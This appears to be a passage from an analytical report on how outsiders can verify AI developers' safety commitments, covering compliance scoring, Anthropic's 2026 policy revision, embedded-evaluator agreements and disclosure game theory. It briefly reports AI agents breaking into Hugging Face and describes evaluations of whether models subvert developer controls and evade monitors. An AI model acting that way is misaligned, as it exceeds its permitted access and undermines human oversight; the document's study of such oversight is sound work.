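Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and applied them to all 16 companies, producing 480 scores. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguity of the commitments, which often left trained readers with a detailed rubric unable to tell at first whether a company had kept its word.

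The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September.

Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
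|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Testing for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two figures for weight security because its abstract and its detailed results treat Palantir differently. The high score for marking AI-generated content is misleading because half of the companies received full marks without making any audio or image models. The other half still averaged 84%.

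The study's main limit is that it scored only public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. A company that kept its excellent security measures secret, which is often sensible, would score zero for them. The average of 53% is therefore not an estimate of how many promises the companies kept.

The scores can also be too high. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company was doing something else that undermined the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because they may have been doing many of these things already. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have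 commercial reasons to do anyway.

Without this evidence, an outside state can't tell a kept promise from a broken one, so it has no reason to treat a developer that keeps its promises differently from one that breaks them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part and what they changed as a result. They also recommend fitting commitments to each company's role, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that barely develops models to secure its model weights.

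### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments covering catastrophic risks. It defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic specified levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the later ones largely undefined, intending to define them as it learned more.

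Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's. This is Anthropic's own account, but outsiders could at least see that the safeguards and the other companies' policies existed.

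On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. The first of its three reasons was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

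The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

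These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

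Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for the most advanced systems. For AI that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states couldn't cause a catastrophe with the system or stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development and publish its findings, and says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

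The new policy also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress on them publicly. Outsiders may therefore learn more about Anthropic's risks than before but have less assurance about how the company will respond to them.

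Critics objected that Anthropic had given up the central part of its policy. Sarah Myers West is a director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry. In the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, she explains that under the pledge, if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". Such a pledge matters most when competitors are close behind, because that is when a company loses the most by stopping. A company that keeps the pledge only when it has a comfortable lead has not committed to stopping in that situation.

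Anthropic's argument about careless competitors may well be right, but outsiders can't easily test it. Any developer could use it to abandon almost any restraint, whether or not its competitors were reckless. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. One can read that in its favour, since it changed the promise openly instead of waiting to break it. But it also means Anthropic dropped the pledge before the situation that would have tested it. The new version took effect the day Anthropic announced it, so anyone relying on the old one had no time to respond.

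A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between 2 April and 8 July. Some may have been minor, but an outsider would still have had to check five new versions in less than five months to know what the company was promising.

The weakness is common to policies of this kind. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and judged that frontier developers' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design. Rost included them because they are the arrangement in force for the most capable systems. He acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement.

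### How much freedom to amend

An unrestricted right to amend a promise can undo even a heavy penalty for breaking it, because the developer can choose whichever way out loses it the least. In the earlier example, a 90% chance of a penalty of 150 was enough to deter a breach worth 100. Now suppose the developer can amend the promise whenever it likes, losing only 20 through bad publicity. It will amend first, then take the 100, for a net gain of 80. The penalty never applies because the developer never breaches the promise.

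A promise that nobody can amend also has risks. If Anthropic had bound itself for ten years to the biology tests of 2023, it would now be relying on tests that its models pass but that don't settle whether the models are dangerous. A company that foresees this may refuse to promise anything, or may promise so little that it never needs an amendment.

One compromise is to fix the purpose and leave the method open. The developer promises that novices will not get useful help with weapons, but may replace an outdated test with a better one. The promise can also let the developer strengthen its safeguards without consent but require consent to weaken them. This works only if everyone agrees on which changes count as strengthening. For example, a stricter filter on biological questions protects the public, but it may stop a hospital laboratory from doing its work.

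Another compromise is to delay when amendments take effect. A ministry that needs a year to move to a new supplier would go 289 days without service if it got only the 76 days' notice that OpenAI gave Cursor. A year's notice would close that gap. The developer could also apply amendments only to new customers, so that existing ones keep their terms until their contracts end. It could go further by giving an outside body a veto over amendments, through a contract or trust that the developer can't undo alone.

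Drafters can also write the exception into the promise from the start. A developer that fears careless competitors could promise to pause unless a named outside body finds that a competitor is going ahead without comparable safeguards. Anthropic took nearly the reverse approach in 2026. It says it will follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, as it usually will be, the first version requires the developer to pause, while the second lets it continue. An outsider should prefer the first, though fewer developers would sign it.

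Advance notice of an amendment protects a rival state only if the state has time to respond usefully. A year is enough to replace a supplier, but it may not be enough to build a defence against a new kind of weapon. If a developer could acquire a decisive capability within the notice period, announcing an amendment might lead the rival to attack before the period ended. A promise to such a state should therefore give the developer no right to weaken the main prohibition unilaterally, even if that means promising much less.

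## How to let outsiders inspect the developer

Even a well-written promise needs someone who can check whether the developer is keeping it. One candidate is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. An evaluator raises the chance of detection only if it can both find a breach and tell people about it. In the earlier example, a breach is worth 100 to the developer and the penalty is 150. Suppose an evaluator with good access has an 80% chance of finding the breach, but outsiders have only a 70% chance of then hearing about it because the developer can edit the evaluator's reports. The combined chance is 56%, so the expected loss is 84 and the developer still gains from the breach. If the chance of outsiders hearing about a discovered breach rises to 90%, the expected loss is 108 and the developer no longer gains.

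### Six choices in an inspection agreement

The developer and the outside party have to agree on who the evaluator is, who pays it, what it may see, whether it may talk to staff, who controls publication, how to mark redactions, and what happens after a bad finding. Developers have some good reasons for secrecy on all of these points.

A developer that selects and pays its own evaluator can replace one that finds too much, which is an argument for letting someone else choose and pay. But few organisations can test frontier models well, and the developer has to trust the evaluator with its secrets. Evaluators can also depend on developers for access. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, takes no fees from AI companies, but it can't assess their internal models unless they let it in. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good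 relationships with the companies affected how it designed the exercise and how often it objected to redactions.

For that exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. An evaluator who sees only the released product would miss most of this. The argument for secrecy is that information can leak, which could let a competitor copy a training method or an attacker learn how to get around a safeguard. Evaluators are targets too. In August 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) says its precautions include restricting most services to approved devices and letting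 researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

Employees can tell an evaluator which documents matter and where the official account is wrong. The developer worries that they will reveal trade secrets, or that a mistaken rumour will end up in a published report. An escort would reassure the developer, but few employees will criticise their company in front of one. OpenAI chose tight supervision for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not decide on their own to disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

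Control of publication matters most when the findings are bad. If the developer can veto a report, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing or found something the developer suppressed. But an evaluator free to publish anything might include instructions for defeating a safeguard. As a compromise, the evaluator usually writes its own conclusions and the developer removes certain kinds of detail.

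A reader who knows that a passage is missing can place less weight on the conclusion. METR stated at the start of its Frontier Risk Report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. But METR decided what counted as important, and it did not mark the removal of some details that supported its main claims. Companies do have some reason to keep even the fact of a removal secret, because competitors could learn that a new training method exists from a note that the company removed two pages about it.

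Companies could also leave METR's exercise silently at any point before approving the use of their non-public information. This probably made them easier to recruit, but a company that disliked where the assessment was heading could have left without readers knowing. A better agreement would specify what happens after a bad finding. The public should hear about it soon, but the developer may need time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. The evaluator could wait 60 days, publish the finding even if the flaw isn't fixed, and later return to check the fix.

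The evaluator also needs some confidence that it won't lose its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) argued publicly that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised, among other things, the sample size and framing of a staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access that October, which is encouraging, but this is only one company's response to one review.

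### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI progress in which he promised to embed outside evaluators. According to Reuters, he said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised "employee-like access" to internal systems. Days later OpenAI said that assessors should also have "editorial independence", but that developers should be able to protect sensitive information and agree on the scope of a test beforehand.

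Both pledges were strong for companies that had often required evaluators to seek approval before publishing. But they were imprecise, because employees have different levels of access and neither pledge specified whether an evaluator would have that of a junior engineer or of the head of safety.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter with more exact terms, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The number of signatories later passed 200. They asked for at least five things:

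- Evaluators with full editorial control, whom no frontier developer owns or governs, who have no other significant business with one, and whose pay never depends on their findings.
- Several evaluation organisations at each company, free to say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
- Openness about methods, findings and access, with unfiltered communication with the board. The company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety.
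- Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- The same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from these terms, though many others are academics with less at stake. The conditions are also open to dispute. A developer may pay its evaluator a fixed fee, and an evaluator that wants its contract renewed may soften its report. The exception for intellectual property could also be large, because how a company trained a model is often both a trade secret and evidence of the model's risks.

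### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, though it said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

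Accenture has a conflict of interest that is hard to reconcile with the Forum's first condition. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. A damaging report on Claude would therefore hurt a business that Accenture is building. A sceptical government would have little reason to assume that Faculty's assessors are independent, though the conflict doesn't show that they will be lenient. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report, so nobody could compare the arrangement with Amodei's pledge.

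Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes much closer to the pledge. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

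Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when the need is great enough. This is a reasonable commercial precaution, but evaluators may need those details because a new design could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR also keeps the team's work from its own researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

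Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because if it removes a sentence that is merely embarrassing, METR can tell readers that the redaction was unjustified.

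Only METR had these terms in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, began in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. A probation period for new evaluators makes some sense, but what Amodei said about editorial control applies only to the upper two tiers.

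METR's funding is also more independent than Accenture's. It pays for this work itself and had raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It refuses payment from AI companies and donations made or directed by their employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has nevertheless questioned its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also discloses that the companies give it access to models and free tokens (units of model use). Its rules remove the most obvious financial pressure, but it still needs the companies to keep giving it access.

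### The dispute over editorial control

Earlier in the week of the METR agreement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The negotiators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

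Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

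A developer can influence a report without having a veto. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They had planned a two-day visit but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their decisions.

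Redactions can also remove much of the support for a published conclusion. In work separate from the embedded programme, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster.

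McCandlish's second reason is serious because publishing the cause of the acceleration could make the problem worse. But a foreign government that can't see the evidence has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR's own team had some disagreements. A second evaluator could read the unredacted report and say publicly whether it reaches the same conclusion. A few more people would then know the secret, but readers would no longer depend on a single organisation.

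### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026).

The three gave a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Balesni he was speaking too much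 to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that all three also denied being the source of a press article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the three described in their open letter. It said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns and had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and was committed to embedding them. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. OpenAI didn't say what information the three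 had mishandled, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is correct, the dismissals could weaken an inspection, because employees who don't know which conversations were forbidden may avoid evaluators altogether. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers said they feared this effect. A developer could reduce the problem by listing in writing what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone for sharing what the list allows. It could also let someone outside management review any dismissal that involves contact with evaluators.

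### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors would receive some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). Each assessor's access depends on its task.

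METR is to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It is also to assess whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch such behaviour, but the scope of that assessment was still under discussion. The research organisation Transluce is to examine whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results when deciding whether to release a model.

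Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct models during training. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes work that adds to a developer's own expertise or capacity as supplementation, which it distinguishes from evaluating safety claims. Goodfire's work is supplementation in this sense, so outsiders should not count it as an inspection. Goodfire also has commercial ties to the industry. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025.

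Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, has the most detailed terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list any questions it couldn't assess.

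OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo can suggest candidates. If any other employee approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

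Under the redaction terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI confirms it, or if Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and August falls outside the agreed period, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing an engineer's mistake as fact. It also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out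 of the report, though Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

| | Evaluator Forum's conditions | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to senior staff doing comparable risk work | Roughly equal to Anthropic's risk assessors, without model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Candid one-on-one conversations | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
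| Publication | Evaluator has full editorial control | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but needs attestation or independent proof for what staff say |
| Redaction | For a limited time, on limited grounds | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR may dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence. Apollo may explain the effect |

The Apollo agreement falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment.

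OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. That may be right, since the Accord requires only an independent auditor or evaluator and doesn't define access, though Altman had promised more.

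### Whose inspector would satisfy a foreign state

OpenAI and Anthropic chose all of these evaluators and mostly asked them to study whether models are dangerous or out of control. Outside states and firms may have other questions. A state that depends on the developer's model wants to know whether the developer plans to withdraw it, and a rival state wants to know whether the developer is building cyberweapons for its home government. A customer firm wants to know whether the developer has used the firm's data to copy its product. METR may be poorly placed to check this at Anthropic because it isn't allowed to see customer data. An outsider should therefore decide what it wants to find out before it argues about who should inspect the developer.

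A nonprofit from the developer's country, such as METR, has the necessary skills and takes no money from the developer. Such a group might satisfy a friendly dependent state. METR also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which European governments may find reassuring. A rival state could see the same connections as evidence that METR belongs to the other side. It might also doubt that an American organisation, subject to American secrecy laws, would reveal a classified project.

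Commercial auditors have the advantage that a foreign state can hire them. A ministry negotiating a large contract could insist on an auditor that it chooses and pays. The ministry should ask for a list of the auditor's other clients, because a large consultancy probably sells the developer's products or hopes to. It may also struggle to find an auditor with enough expertise, since Anthropic and OpenAI employ many of the people who understand frontier models best.

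The AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't need a developer's money. It also has experience. In 2024 it tested an Anthropic model with its American counterpart, which FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes as the first joint evaluation by the two. But it works for the British government, so although Britain can rely on it and some of Britain's allies might, a rival of the United States has little reason to. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents such testing as collaboration with "allied governments" under voluntary agreements. A developer can end these agreements, whereas the European Commission has legal powers to inspect.

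An inspector named by the foreign state would convince that state the most, but would also alarm the developer the most, because the inspector could pass trade secrets to a competitor in their own country or details of safeguards to an intelligence agency. The developer's home government might also forbid the inspection. When the United States barred non-US nationals from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a foreign inspector could not lawfully have tested them.

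The foreign state has secrets to protect as well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations must protect both sides' privacy, and that current methods protect the evaluator's particularly badly. For example, a government might want to know whether a model could help someone attack its electricity grid. If it runs the test on the developer's computers, its questions may reveal where the grid is weakest.

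A workable compromise is for the developer and a dependent state to agree on a list of evaluators. The state picks one from the list, pays it and writes the questions, and the evaluator reports to both sides at the same time. The developer can keep a hostile organisation off the list, but it can't choose the most lenient evaluator on it.

A rival state would probably need to send its own inspector. The developer and the state could each name one, and the two could examine a narrow question together, such as whether a particular model had been trained to attack power stations. They would work under escort on the developer's devices, and publish only an agreed answer or the fact that they disagreed. OpenAI placed much the same restrictions on METR and Redwood in the summer. Such restrictions are poorly suited to a safety researcher looking for unknown problems, but a developer may not admit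 a rival's inspector without them.

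## Where disclosure alone fails to build trust

If lack of information is an outsider's only reason to distrust a developer, inspections and accurate reports may be enough to reassure it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a costly Cold War mistake that better information might have prevented. By 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and could have hundreds by 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about his factories' output. The United States rapidly built up its own force, and had 40 missiles by the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4.

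Even then, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The truth might have prevented the build-up if it had been known in 1957 rather than 1961.

Disclosure works best when a fear rests on a factual mistake. If a hospital wrongly believes that a developer trains models on its patient records, the developer can let an auditor check. Most fears that outsiders have about developers are harder to settle.

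### Choosing what to show

A developer that writes its own report can publish the favorable facts and leave out the rest, so the report can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 AI companies disclose. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports about their main model. The researchers gathered public information on the other six, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Companies could then correct their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly 10 points.

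The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. The companies' choices about what to disclose are more revealing than their total scores.

| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Which risks the company considered | 9 |
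| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

Good results on capability tests help sell a model, but publishing its risks may expose the company to lawsuits. The last row matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen in training. Companies also disclosed little that would help a rival state or a competitor, averaging 29% on the group of indicators that includes a model's largest government contracts and business users.

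The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but this doesn't prove that companies became much more secretive. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, some of the others became stricter, and the researchers added companies they had not scored before.

An outsider can reasonably assume the worst about whatever a developer leaves out only if developers with nothing to hide usually disclose it. Suppose 20 of 100 developers secretly train on their customers' data, and all 20 keep quiet. If 72 of the 80 innocent developers publish proof of their innocence, 28 developers are silent, and 71% of those are guilty. If only 20 innocent developers publish proof, 80 are silent and 25% of those are guilty, barely above the 20% for all developers.

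Outsiders can get around this by writing the questions themselves, as Wan and colleagues did. A ministry could attach its own list to a contract and treat an unanswered question as a bad answer. It would still have to check the answers, because a company can be very open and still behave badly. The Index gives points for disclosing information, whatever the information reveals. On some indicators, a company can even earn the point by saying it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

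### Projects that nobody mentions

A developer can prove that a project exists by showing it to an inspector, but it can't use documents to prove that it has no others, because the inspector can't tell a complete list of models from one that leaves a model out.

South Africa pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971. When it refused international inspections, the United States became suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it. South Africa still completed its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, other governments did not realise how far the programme had advanced.

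Very large AI projects may be harder to hide. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state probably couldn't keep secret a national project to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. With current methods, they argue, the project would need the very largest data centres. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

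This partly reassures a rival state that fears an enormous project, especially if technical verification can show what large data centres are doing. It doesn't help a customer that suspects ten of the developer's engineers are copying its product, because a team that small, using an ordinary amount of computing power, would leave nothing for an outsider to notice.

### Plans that change

Disclosure describes what a developer is doing now, while outsiders mostly worry about what it will do later. Even a company's openness can change quickly. Of the six companies that Wan and colleagues scored in all three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second-last. Changes to the indicators may explain part of this, but not why AI21 Labs, still one of the most open companies, disclosed its energy use in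 2024 and not in 2025.

A state that depends on a developer's model particularly needs to know when the developer will retire it. Six of the 13 companies had no public procedure for updating and retiring models, and the others could presumably rewrite theirs.

Whether information about present conduct is enough to build trust depends on what each side would gain by changing course. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would too, and races only because it fears the other is racing.

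Suppose each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A side should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. An inspection that raised its estimate of that chance from 5% to 30% would change its decision, even though it would still think the other side would probably race.

If racing alone brings 12 instead of 2, the two sides are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Proof that the other side is holding back doesn't help, because it only reveals a chance to race alone. Verification doesn't change the payoffs, as Katzke and Futerman point out, so only a commitment that changes them would help.

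Their case for a trust dilemma assumes that governments are rational and well informed, and that racing would carry a serious risk of war or of losing control of the AI. A government that thought these risks were small might see a prisoner's dilemma instead. Many commercial promises are also closer to a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example of a firm that builds on a developer's model, the developer would still profit from cutting the firm off even if the firm could read every document the developer has. The firm might at least learn from regular reports that the developer's plans were changing, which is useful if it has time to leave.

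### Information that makes a race worse

Some disclosures are dangerous because they convince other states that their fears are justified. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They argue that statements like this give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. A developer that then published proof of a huge technical lead would make that fear worse.

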